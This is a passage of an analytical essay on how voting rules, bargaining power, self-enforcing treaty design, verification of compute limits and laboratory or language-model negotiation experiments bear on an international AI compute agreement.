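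Majority voting would let B and C together lower the cap to 25. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the less worried of the two powers could simply wait.

### Counting votes

When an organisation gives its members different numbers of votes, a member's power can be quite different from its share of the votes. The American lawyer John Banzhaf made this point about local legislatures in the 1960s. *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor* (de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues, 2026) describes his objection to "dummy players", members who have votes but can never change a result. Banzhaf wanted each representative's chance of casting the decisive vote to be proportional to the size of their constituency. County governments in New York State still use weighted voting.

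To calculate the Banzhaf index, one lists every group of members with enough votes to win and counts, for each member, how many of those groups would lose without it. A member's power is its share of the total count for all members. Suppose a council needs four of seven votes to make a decision, and A has three votes while B and C have two each. Any two members can win together, so each member is needed in two groups and has one third of the power. A's extra vote gives it no additional power.

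Now D joins with one vote, which raises the quota to five of the eight votes. A can still win with either B or C, but B and C have only four votes between them and need D as well. A is decisive in five groups, B and C in three each and D in one. A's share of the power has therefore risen from 33 percent to 42 percent (five of the twelve decisive positions), even though its share of the votes has fallen from 43 to 38 percent. A second newcomer with one vote would reduce A's power only to 38 percent, still above the original 33 percent.

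*Power and size* (Brams and Affuso, 1976) called this the paradox of new members and found real cases in the US Electoral College and the Council of Ministers of the European Community. In the original Community of six, a weighted decision needed 12 votes out of 17. Luxembourg had one vote and every other member had an even number, so Luxembourg could never turn a losing total into a winning one. When Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973, Luxembourg received two votes out of 58 and the quota became 41. Its share of the votes fell by almost half, but its two votes could now be decisive, for instance when added to the 40 held by the four largest members.

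Karos, in *A note on monotonic power indices, smaller coalitions and new members*, proves that the paradox can arise under any voting rule that allows deadlock, in which neither a group nor everyone outside it has enough votes to win. Montero (2010), in *The Paradox of New Members in the EU Council of Ministers*, examines it with a bargaining model instead of a power index. Such models can produce the same effect even when members are dividing a fixed budget. Other researchers found the paradox fairly common in simulations, but doubted its practical importance because its average size in moderately large bodies was small.

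The example is at least a reason not to judge a compute treaty's council by the number of seats. But the Banzhaf index depends on the strong assumption that every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely. It leaves out whether B and C ever agree and what A could do after losing. Under a consensus rule, it gives the United States and Malta exactly the same power, which nobody negotiating a compute limit would believe.

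### Why weaker states accept terms they dislike

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) assume that states design institutions to advance "their joint interests". They also assume that states value future gains enough to cooperate, that institutions are costly to create and run, and that governments dislike risk. They then work out which design suits which problem.

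If states have strong incentives to cheat, Koremenos and colleagues expect them to restrict membership, partly because punishing one violator can force the others to suspend cooperation among themselves. If the dispute is about who gets what, they expect a wider membership, because falling behind one partner matters less in a large group and a state can make up the loss elsewhere. A compute limit has both problems, so the two conjectures conflict. In discussing arms control, they argue that enforcement would matter more than any disagreement over the levels of weapons if a first strike could paralyse an opponent. This suggests that if a secret training run could be equally decisive, the founders should keep the group small.

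Koremenos and colleagues deliberately set aside the bargaining and explain only the broad features of its outcome. They recognise that a few strong states may dominate an issue. But if joint interests explain the design, it is hard to see how a member could end up worse off for joining. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, considers such explanations weak and incomplete for informal organisations.

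Lloyd Gruber's *Ruling the World* (2000) explains how a state can join an agreement voluntarily and still lose by it. Some states have what Gruber called go-it-alone power, meaning they can proceed without the others and so remove the status quo as an option. Suppose India values a world without any agreement at 5, joining a chip-control club at 3 and being left outside that club at 1. India would prefer no club, but once the United States and China have founded one, it can only choose between 3 and 1, so it joins. No one has forced it to sign, but it is worse off than before. This result requires that the founders gain from going ahead without India and that staying out does it real harm. MIRI's plan for chip embargoes and sanctions would roughly meet the second condition.

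*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) models a superpower that can act alone or with an ally when others veto its proposals. This ability produces agreements that would otherwise fail, but usually not on the superpower's ideal terms. On the compute scale, suppose C, which wants a cap of 25, could impose it on everyone by withholding chips, at a loss to itself equal to one step on the scale. D, which used to refuse anything below 27, will now accept any cap from 25 up, because the alternative is 25. C will accept up to 26 to avoid the loss from acting alone. They can therefore agree on a cap between 25 and 26, which A and B would also accept.

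A superpower's threat to act alone has to be believable. Voeten found that uncertainty about whether the superpower would act can end in unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid. For the United States at present, the obvious alternative to an agreement is to keep building AI, which leads to a looser compute limit. If it came to fear AI, it could use its power over chips to press other states towards a stricter limit.

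### Why a strong state accepts rules

Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that powerful states accept organisations in which others can outvote them, despite the leverage their outside options give them, because they keep informal control. The book studies the International Monetary Fund, the World Trade Organization and the European Union. In Stone's account, the leading state lets the others have more formal say than its power would require, and they let it override the usual procedures when its vital interests are at stake. The others tolerate this because the organisation would be worth much less without the leading state. The leading state overrides procedures sparingly because each intervention gives the others less reason to take part.

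A compute agency could work like this under almost any voting rule. Fifteen governments might have equal votes on where to send inspectors while the Director-General relied on American satellites to find the sites. Stone's bargain depends on the leader's vital interests being at stake only occasionally. If the US government regarded every large training run as vital, it would intervene constantly, and the other members would have little reason to stay.

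In *After Victory* (2001), G. John Ikenberry studied the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argued that a strong state may want rules that really bind it, because its postwar advantage won't last and ruling by force takes a lot of resources. If it limits its own use of power through institutions, weaker states have less reason to fear domination or abandonment and are more willing to accept an order that suits it and may outlast its advantage.

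This works only if institutions are hard to abandon once power has shifted and if the leader cares about what happens then. The American government's incentive to accept limits therefore depends on whether it expects its lead in AI to last. If it expected Chinese developers to catch up, it would have a reason to lock in a limit while it still had more bargaining power, but if it expected its lead to grow until no rival could challenge it, it would gain little from restraint now.

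Thompson argues in *Coercion Through IOs* that a powerful state can benefit from seeking a broad organisation's approval for coercion, even if the organisation's decisions bind no one. Foreign governments and publics can learn something about the state's intentions and the likely consequences from how a varied membership responds. They would learn less from the approval of a group of friendly states. On this view, a more diverse membership would make a compute council's approval of sanctions, for example, more valuable to the United States. It would also make approval harder to get, so the United States would have some reason to moderate its proposals. But the United States could still act without approval if it accepted less international support.

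### Why self-enforcing agreements are small or shallow

No authority can force a sovereign state into a treaty, so states also have to want to join and stay. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) therefore looks for agreements that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the work that followed. Without additional incentives, typically only two or three countries join. Under common assumptions about costs and benefits, the number never exceeds four, however many countries there are.

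Suppose there are ten identical states, and a state that shows restraint loses 5 but gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 2. One state acting alone loses 3 overall, and two acting together lose 1 each. Three gain 1 each, since they receive 6 and lose 5. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop and it gets nothing, so it stays. A fourth state would get 3 by joining, but it already gets 6 as an outsider, so it stays out. The agreement therefore stops at three members, although each state would gain 15 if all ten took part.

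An entry-into-force condition could discourage states from staying out. If the treaty needs all ten states, a state that refuses gets nothing, whereas it would get 15 by joining. But after one refusal, the other nine could still gain 13 each by dropping the condition. A state that foresees this will refuse, wait for the others to go ahead, and collect 18 itself. The condition is more convincing when the others can't manage without the holdout, as when the United States refuses to join a compute limit.

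A penalty for leaving can also hold more states together, as Grabisch and colleagues found in their own example. With these ten states, leaving saves a member 3 whatever the size of the group, so an exit penalty above 3 would keep all ten in, though it wouldn't persuade any state to join. If the only penalty were damage to a state's reputation, worth 2, all ten would be tempted to leave. If the treaty then required only half as much restraint, leaving would save 1.5 and all ten would stay, but each would gain 7.5 instead of 15. Negotiators in this position can choose between deep cuts by three states and shallow cuts by all ten.

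Admitting states that differ from one another doesn't solve the problem. In a model by Pavlova and de Zeeuw that Grabisch and colleagues describe, large coalitions are stable only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. These countries contribute little to the common good, so the larger agreement achieves not much more than a smaller one would. The same could be true of a compute treaty with 150 signatories, most of them without a large data centre.

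Barrett's result is less discouraging for AI because so few countries can train the largest models that a coalition of two or three could cover nearly all the activity that matters. The result also assumes that a state gives up more by restraining itself than it gains from its own restraint, which may not hold for AI. If each state gained 6 from its own restraint instead of 2, it would hold back whatever the others did. Whether governments see AI this way depends on how likely and how bad they think a catastrophe is.

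### Models of AI agreements

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, build their model around that judgement. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and ask how bad losing control must be, on that scale, before pausing becomes the better choice.

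If losing control of AI would be harmful enough, each state pauses out of self-interest. If the harm would be low, both race, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, there are cases where both would pause if each trusted the other to do the same. In other cases, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races, because the frontrunner is likely to win even at a slower pace and the laggard sees a small chance to overtake. A large lead can therefore make a state more willing to stop, even though its better outside option would suggest the opposite. The Trump administration has drawn the other conclusion from its lead, perhaps because it thinks losing control would be much less harmful.

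In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the leader proposes a level of monitoring for a mutual pause, and the follower accepts or refuses. In the main example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country before monitoring costs, an open race is worth 1, and a successful secret advance is worth 3.2. The leader gains nothing from being the one to propose, because both countries prefer the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating. The model therefore doesn't allow the kind of steering that is possible with a choice between caps of 26 and 27.

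Gan assumes that a pause preserves each country's share of future strategic control, and finds that unequal shares make the pause harder to sustain. With equal shares, the two countries can sustain a planned 36-month pause until about month 19. If the leader would get 60 percent, they can sustain it only until about month 3, because the follower gains less from a pause that freezes its inferior position and more from breaking out of it. Unequal computing power, by contrast, makes a pause easier to sustain. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would require more monitoring than the two countries would be willing to pay for. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the direction of these effects is more informative than the number of months.

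*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of chips that could enforce rules themselves, offers a standard for comparing agreements. It models the world as two blocs and treats an agreement as more stable the less it improves the first defector's chance of winning the AI race. By this standard, an agreement that makes a departing party disable its chips is better than one that lets it keep them.

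None of these three models includes a vote or a third state. Roussel and colleagues defend using two players because computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated. That is reasonable for studying whether the United States and China would pause, but it leaves out the suppliers, who could change what the two leading states expect from refusing to pause.

Gan's formulas can be used to estimate roughly what suppliers could do. If they punished open racing so that it was worth 0.8 to each country instead of 1, and the other payoffs stayed the same, both countries would gain more from the pause and pay for more monitoring. They could then sustain the pause past month 24. But if the suppliers pushed the value of racing below 0.6, which is what a country gets by waiting while its rival advances, neither country would resume the race after catching the other cheating. Cheating would then go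 unpunished, and the pause would collapse. To make a pause last longer, the suppliers would have to make racing less attractive but still leave each country willing to race if the other cheated.

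## Studies of verification and what it does to the limits states accept

In Gan's model, monitoring is only an expense, but governments negotiating arms control have usually worried more about what inspectors would see than about what they would cost. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this worry explains why states sign so few agreements to limit weapons. Inspections strong enough to catch cheating may also reveal secrets that the other side could use in a war or an arms race. If they reveal too much, no level of inspection is acceptable to both governments.

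### Detection and exposure

Suppose a state that breaks an agreement gains 4 if it goes undetected and loses 6 if it is caught. If inspectors detect cheating with probability p, the expected gain from cheating is 4(1 − p) − 6p, or 4 − 10p, which falls to zero when p reaches 0.4. Suppose also that the agreement is worth 3 to the leading state, but inspection reduces that value by 5p because more thorough inspectors learn more of its secrets. The leading state will accept any p up to 0.6, so the parties can settle anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. If the same inspections reduce the value by 10p, it will accept p only up to 0.3, which is too low to deter cheating, so no agreement is possible.

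It wouldn't help if every other party were willing to accept an inspection level of 0.9. When all parties face the same inspections, the party with the most to hide, relative to what it gains from the agreement, limits how much anyone can check. If an agreement is possible, a leading state that makes the final offer will propose 0.4, the lowest level that works.

In Coe and Vaynman's more general model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches and can respond by attacking or arming itself. If inspections revealed only whether the first state was complying, the two could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make inspections as thorough as necessary. The obstacle is that the watching state may learn enough from inspections to prefer attacking to keeping its promise.

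Their historical evidence is largely what officials wrote at the time. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might show how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections of Soviet missile sites, then decided it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two superpowers signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, after American negotiators found a less revealing method. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. In the example above, the sensor would reduce the cost of inspection from 10p to about 5p.

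The arms races in these cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes the cases important but doesn't show that fear of exposure caused that spending. Domestic politics is a rival explanation, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home object because the other side, fearing exposure, refuses inspections strict enough to convince the hawks that it won't cheat. That is plausible but hard to check. In a 2026 book, Vaynman gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

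### What inspectors of AI would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes requiring AI developers to declare their model weights and training code, along with their training and usage data. The weights and code are a developer's most valuable secrets, and a rival could use them as soon as it had a copy. Inspectors would use technology that let them test the files without taking them away.

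Inspectors would have to establish that a developer did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that its known data centres did nothing else, and that it had no hidden ones. Baker and colleagues point out that a scheme is about as reliable as the weakest of these checks.

The search for hidden data centres starts with tracking chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. In future, chips might report their location. Servers at known places would send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply would prove that the chip was nearby. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that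 a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

Existing chips are harder to track than new ones, which come from only a few factories. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, 15.7 million of which it could trace to the company that owned them. They think investigators could trace much of the rest, but that on the order of a million chips would still be unaccounted for. MIRI's sixteen-chip limit would have little effect until inspectors had found most of those.

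To check how a known data centre is used, inspectors would compare the computing it could have done with the computing it can prove it did. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 95 percent of that time, the remaining 5 percent is enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. That would be precise enough to enforce a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would require inspectors to account for almost 99 percent of the chip-hours.

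Inspectors could get part of the proof by repeating some of the training. The developer would save snapshots as it trained the model, and inspectors would rerun selected stretches to see whether they got the same result. They would do this in a small data centre that both sides had examined and secured. Large amounts of data could enter it, but only a short answer, such as pass or fail, could leave. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for an earlier step, recording the data that moves in and out of a group of chips. The method would provide raw evidence of how the chips were used without requiring a processor that both sides trusted, but someone would still have to check that evidence against the rules.

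Inspectors can also use interviews and whistleblower programmes. A large secret project needs many engineers, any of whom might report it or contradict a colleague in an interview. Baker and colleagues consider these the simplest methods to introduce, but how well they work depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

### What is ready

The table combines the judgements of Ansari, Baker and colleagues, and Scher and Thiergart.

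| What parties would check | Possible now | Still in development |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips are | Inspectors count them and install cameras | Chips that prove their own location |
| Chip production | Analysis of trade data, monitoring of new factories | A registry that follows each chip from the factory |
| Use of data centres | Billing records and power readings, if the operator cooperates | Secure meters, recording devices and reruns in a trusted facility |
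| Test results | Tests on a model that the developer supplies | Proof that the tested model is the one in use, without exposing its weights |
| What staff know | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Better evidence of how often they reveal violations |

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that algorithms improve quickly and that developers can spread training over many small sites, both of which make verification harder. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one suitable device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

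Ansari expects a longer wait for meters and locks built into chips. Development would take between 18 months and four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. The estimates differ mainly because attaching a device to an old chip is quicker than replacing the chip. Ansari also warns that the concentration of chip-making, which makes it possible to impose such features, could weaken by about 2032. If work had begun in 2026, the built-in features would be widespread between roughly 2031 and 2034, possibly after that concentration had weakened.

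These reviews support one another less than their similar conclusions suggest. Miles Brundage worked on both the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher on both the Harack report and his own with Thiergart. Ansari's timetable comes from an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues, and Aarne also co-wrote the Harack report. Ansari rated each method from published papers instead of consulting a panel of engineers. The bigger weakness is that many of these devices have yet to be built or stress-tested.

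Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors with enough freedom inside a data centre could start now, without waiting for secure meters. But a government with secrets would refuse that access. Until those meters exist, inspecting a working data centre will probably cost the leading state closer to 10p than to 5p.

### How verification changes the limits

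Negotiators tend to set limits on things that inspectors can count. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s restricted the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could see them. The same governments discussed limits on air and land forces but agreed on none. A factory that made airliners could soon make bombers, and the inspections needed to tell which it was making would have exposed too much. Coe and Vaynman note that the treaties reduced spending on large warships for over a decade, while states continued to arm in other ways.

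Inspectors can count chips and FLOP under an AI agreement, much as they can count warships under a naval one. But governments worry about capability, such as whether a model can help somebody build a biological weapon, and a FLOP count doesn't measure that. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that inspectors could verify a compute limit perfectly and the limit could still fail to achieve its purpose. A FLOP ceiling also favours whichever country has the more efficient training methods, because its developers get a more capable model from the same allowance.

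Verification is harder when a technology has both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to limit a military technology without giving up its valuable civilian uses. A data centre is easiest to inspect when it is switched off, because inspectors don't need to learn anything about its work. Koopmanschap and Barten accordingly treat shutdown as the last resort when inspectors can't be sure what the chips are doing. Blunt rules, such as a shutdown, are therefore easier to verify than rules that depend on how chips are used, and the state with the most chips would lose the most from them.

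Testing models exposes more information than counting chips. Testers need access to the weights, or to a secure system that runs them, and proof that developers haven't substituted a different model. Scher and Thiergart think chips could soon provide a basic version of such a system, but existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-resourced government. A leading state that accepts the exposure from chip counts could therefore still refuse tests. It might offer to have its own national body run the tests instead, but other parties would have to trust the results.

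Agreements may omit some subjects altogether. Harack and colleagues expect states to have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, even after five years of work, because armed forces would have to reveal too much. An agreement confined to what inspectors can check would cover commercial data centres but leave military systems mostly unregulated, which would favour the states with the most advanced armed forces.

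Verification also affects how strict a limit can be. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement allowing a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one allowing none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. In the earlier example, the leading state loses 10p from inspection. If a looser compute limit halves the gain from undetected cheating to 2, deterrence requires a p of only 0.25, and the leading state will accept that much inspection if the looser limit is still worth at least 2.5 to it. So a state with many secrets can weaken an agreement without disputing the limit itself, by refusing the inspections that a stricter limit would need.

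### Who does the checking

A government that relies on its own intelligence services doesn't have to admit foreign inspectors, but it can verify only a loose limit. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find data centres of about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but are much less reliable below that size. The estimate comes from one open study and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Intelligence agencies may do better. At full speed, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, about four months for 10²⁶ and little more than a day for 10²⁴. Satellites might therefore be enough to verify a ceiling of 10²⁷ operations, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ would need inspectors on the ground. Satellites also can't show what the chips are computing.

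This arrangement favours the United States and China, since few other governments could do the same. It may suit China better than the United States. Coe and Vaynman found that American officials wanted inspections because they thought their open society was easier to watch than the Soviet Union, and that Moscow resisted inspections for the same reason.

Other parties would have to trust what the two powers told them. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. A government asked to support sanctions over a secret training run could be relying on an equally poor claim.

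If the two largest powers inspected each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, both would learn far more than they could from satellites, but each would expose its secrets to the rival best able to use them. According to Ansari, the tools for a bilateral agreement, such as software that checks where chips are, are generally closer to being usable than those a multilateral treaty would need. Ansari therefore expects bilateral arrangements to come first, as they did with nuclear weapons. That would favour the two powers, because they would design the system before anyone else joined and could agree privately to overlook each other's breaches.

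An international inspectorate could in principle avoid the conflict between detection and exposure by seeing everything it needed but telling the parties only whether a state had complied. The agency in the fifteen-member draft would work much like this, unlike the one in MIRI's later draft.

An inspected state has to trust the inspectors to keep its secrets. After the Gulf War, the UN commission UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Some of the most disputed sites were his palaces and the offices of the service that guarded him, where inspectors could have learned how to get to him. Coe and Vaynman attribute Hussein's obstruction of the inspections to fear for his life and his regime, though American officials took it as evidence of hidden weapons.

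Suppose the leading state loses 10p if a rival inspects it and 5p if a trustworthy agency does. If it thinks there is an even chance that the rival has penetrated the agency, its expected loss is 7.5p and it will accept a p of exactly 0.4. If it were any more suspicious, no agreement would be possible. An agency that kept its secrets would help governments without large intelligence services, as well as any great power that feared its rival's inspectors, while poor security would help the states with the best spies.

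### Whether pooled inspection helps smaller parties

Pooled inspection might give smaller parties influence they would otherwise lack, but none of these studies measures that effect. Baker and colleagues examine methods without addressing which organisation should use them, and so do Koopmanschap and Barten.

Smaller parties would at least gain information. Brazil can't find out for itself what happens inside a data centre in Nevada, but as a member of an inspectorate it would receive a finding that didn't come from the US government. It could use that finding to decide whether to support sanctions or stay in the agreement.

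Pooling could also give smaller parties some say over how thorough inspections are. At a cost of 5p, the leading state would propose a detection probability of 0.4 but tolerate 0.6, so a council in which smaller parties had a majority could insist on more inspection than the leading state wanted. At 7.5p there would be no room to bargain. The smaller parties' influence therefore depends on how well the inspectorate protects the leading state's secrets.

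Iraq is a discouraging precedent, because UN inspectors gave the strongest state, the United States, access that it could use for its own purposes, and it still invaded in 2003. But Iraq was a defeated country, and others had imposed the inspections on it. No international body inspected the strongest state in any of Coe and Vaynman's cases, so the cases don't show whether such a body could restrain that state.

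Countries that make chips and chipmaking machinery would have influence under any arrangement that tracks chip production, because tracking has to start in their factories. Countries with neither factories nor large data centres have much less to offer, and Ansari cites research suggesting that they have little chance of shaping AI through controls on compute.

Smaller parties would gain more if a large training run couldn't start until several governments had approved it with digital keys. A state holding one of the required keys could block an American training run without a vote or an inspection. The same kind of technology could also strengthen American dominance if Washington alone controlled the permissions that kept chips running, and Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist that. Nobody has built a prototype of the shared-key version, which Ansari rates as speculative.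 Its designers would still have to decide which governments held keys and what would happen if one didn't respond.

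## Laboratory experiments and simulated negotiations

A government with a key that could stop a training run would hold a veto. Economists have tested what vetoes are worth by paying students to divide money under different voting rules. If only the voting rule differs between groups, a consistent difference in earnings must come from the rule. This kind of comparison is almost never possible with real treaties.

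### What a veto is worth

Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, had 160 students at the University of Nottingham bargain in small anonymous groups over how to divide 120 points, worth three or four pence each. Every member of a group proposed a division, the computer picked one at random, and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the group tried again, for up to twenty rounds. Each student played ten games with changing partners and earned £12 on average.

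In the three-player games, one strong player had three votes and two weak players had two each. When a division needed four votes, any two players could pass it without the third, and the strong player earned 41 points on average, hardly more than the others. When it needed five, nothing could pass without the strong player, whose average rose to 70. The veto was worth about 28 points, nearly a quarter of the total.

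In theory, the veto should have been worth far more. Delay carries no penalty in this game, so a veto player can wait while the weak players compete to be included, and the theoretical solution gives the veto player 118 of the 120 points. The students never reached that split, but they did learn. Over the last four games the veto player averaged 79 points, and by then no veto player accepted an offer of 40.

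In Kagel, Sung and Winter's *Veto power in committees* (2010), the money to be divided shrank after each failed vote. It shrank by half in some committees and by 5 percent in others, according to Sung's *Dissertation abstract*. Committees with a veto player took longer to agree and reached less consensus, and the players without a veto were much more willing to compromise than those with one. Drouvelis and colleagues give figures from an earlier version of the study for the games in which the money shrank more slowly. In the smallest possible winning groups, a veto player got 62 percent of the money if it had made the offer and 52 percent if someone else had.

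Veto holders may care less about the strength of their veto than one would expect. In *Why do People Veto?* (2000), players who made offers feared stronger veto powers, but those who received offers cared only about having a veto at all. If governments felt the same way, a treaty could give them a weak blocking right, such as the power to delay a decision, instead of an absolute veto, though a great power's lawyers would probably notice the difference.

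A treaty usually stays in force until the parties change it, so they may bargain over the same terms many times. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, recreated this situation with 96 students in San Diego, grouped in committees of three. In each round, a committee divided 60 units, worth two dollars. A new division needed the votes of the member with a veto and one other member. If it failed, the previous round's division stayed in place. A die roll decided whether there would be another round.

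The veto player can gain in such a game by winning over one of the other two members at the other's expense, then switching between them. Suppose everyone starts with 20. The veto player proposes 35 for itself, 25 for the second member and nothing for the third, and the second member accepts. In the next round it proposes 50 for itself, 10 for the third member and nothing for the second. The third member accepts because 10 is better than nothing, and the veto player now has five sixths of the money.

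The student committees also drifted toward giving the veto player most of the money. Once a division gave the veto player at least two thirds, the next one did too in 97 or 98 percent of cases. Near-equal divisions survived 80 percent of the time in games with a three-in-four chance of another round, and 55 percent of the time in games with an even chance. Nunnari's theory predicts that near-equal divisions will break down immediately, but some committees kept them for longer.

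A single compute ceiling gives a veto player less scope for this, because raising the ceiling for one party raises it for all. Chip quotas and exemptions are more vulnerable, since one government can gain them at another's expense. Nunnari also proves, under certain assumptions about strategy, that the drift stops if the veto player can never make proposals, though the experiment didn't test this. MIRI's two-power draft only partly separates the right to veto from the right to propose, because the governments that can veto a new ceiling also choose the head of the agency that proposes it.

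### What a new member changes

The Nottingham experiment also included a four-player game with the same votes as the enlarged council in the earlier Banzhaf example, where adding a member with one vote raised A's power from 33 to 42 percent. The table gives average earnings in points.

| Game | Votes held | Votes needed | Strong player | Each weak player | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, no veto | 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 41 | 39 | – |
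| Three players, veto | 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 70 | 25 | – |
| Four players | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 5 | 53 | 30 | 8 |

The newcomer raised the strong player's share of the money from 34 percent in the game without a veto to 44 percent. The index's prediction was surprisingly close, given that it doesn't account for bargaining. The strong player did about as well as before when it was in a winning pair. It earned more overall because it was in 85 percent of the smallest winning groups, up from 63 percent.

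The same newcomer hurt a strong player that had started with a veto. The number of votes needed stayed at five, and the two weak players could now reach it with the newcomer and without the strong player. They formed that group in only 12 percent of games, but being able to form it let them demand more. In the last four games, the strong player kept about 66 points when it made a deal with one weak player, compared with 77 when it had a veto.

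This result gives some support to the idea that more parties would restrain the United States, but the game differs from a real agreement in an important way. Players who excluded the strong player could still divide all 120 points, whereas a compute limit without the United States would achieve much less. Enlarging a council would therefore remove only the formal American veto.

*Legislative bargaining with heterogeneous disagreement values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2018) studies players who would receive different amounts if talks broke down. In its model, a player with a better fallback expects to earn more if every player must agree. Under any weaker voting rule, a better fallback can reduce what a player expects to earn, because the others prefer partners who will accept less. A state with a good fallback should therefore insist on consensus. The voting rule matters less for a state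 the agreement can't work without, because the others can't replace it with one that would accept less.

### Thresholds for taking part

A requirement that a set number of states ratify a treaty before it takes effect resembles what economists call a minimum participation rule. In experiments on such rules, players can keep their money or pay some of it into a fund that benefits everyone. They can also set up an institution that makes its members pay, but because the fund benefits non-members too, each player has a reason to stay out and let the others form it.

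*Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2013) compares three rules: one requires every player to join, one requires only some to join, and one aims for full participation but settles for less if that fails. Requiring everyone to join is the most effective once the institution exists, because nobody remains outside to benefit for free. Under the third rule, players can hold out just as states can in the ten-state treaty described earlier.

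Unequal players must also agree on how much each will give up. *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision* compares three kinds of minimum for players who start with different amounts of money: the same sum from everyone, the same share from everyone, or a share that rises with wealth. A treaty on AI chips might similarly require every country to give up 50,000 chips, require every country to give up 10 percent of its chips, or require a higher percentage from the largest owners than from the rest. The United States would presumably prefer the same number for every country. The players in the experiment treated the required minimum as a norm. If governments did the same, a low minimum in a treaty could discourage some of them from doing more.

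Kesternich, Gallier and Sturm found that players who voted on how to share the burden earned no less than players whose rule the experimenters had imposed. In a discussion paper, Gallier, Kesternich and Sturm studied votes that failed because too few members backed any rule, which left the group to contribute voluntarily. These groups gave less than groups that never held a vote and were told to contribute voluntarily.

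The comparison doesn't establish that a failed AI treaty would leave governments less cooperative than no attempt at all. The experimenters didn't choose which votes failed, and groups that can't agree on a rule may contain more selfish people to begin with, so the failed votes may have revealed an existing difference rather than caused one.

The students in these experiments had no armies and answered to no legislatures. In Nottingham they couldn't talk to one another, and they changed partners too often to build reputations. They also knew exactly what they would receive if no one agreed, whereas governments disagree about whether an AI race would end in victory or catastrophe. The experiments are therefore better evidence of the direction of a rule's effect than of how large that effect would be on a great power.

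A war game with officials could include much of what the experiments with students lacked, such as a hostile parliament or a false intelligence report. But each game gives only one result, which may depend on who took part. To learn how a voting rule affects the outcome, the organisers would have to repeat the same crisis many times under different rules, which would take a great deal of officials' time.

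### Negotiations between language models

Language models make it easy to repeat a negotiation many times. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which six parties negotiate over a project such as an airport. One party proposes the project, and another funds it and can veto any deal. The rest include beneficiaries, opponents and groups such as environmentalists who want restrictions. The parties have to settle five issues, whose options combine into 720 possible deals, and each party scores the deals by its own secret system. A deal succeeds if it meets the minimum score of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder, and about 55 of the 720 deals do.

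With the best instructions the researchers found, GPT-4 reached a successful deal in 81 percent of runs, but the deal satisfied all six parties in only 33 percent. When the researchers removed the instruction to infer what the other parties wanted, the success rate fell to 60 percent. A greedy party could change how the other parties behaved, and they sometimes rewarded its demands. GPT-4 scored higher than the weaker GPT-3.5 in the same role, which suggests that governments using AI negotiators of unequal quality might get unequal treaties. Because the funder had a veto in every run, the effect of the veto can't be measured from this game.

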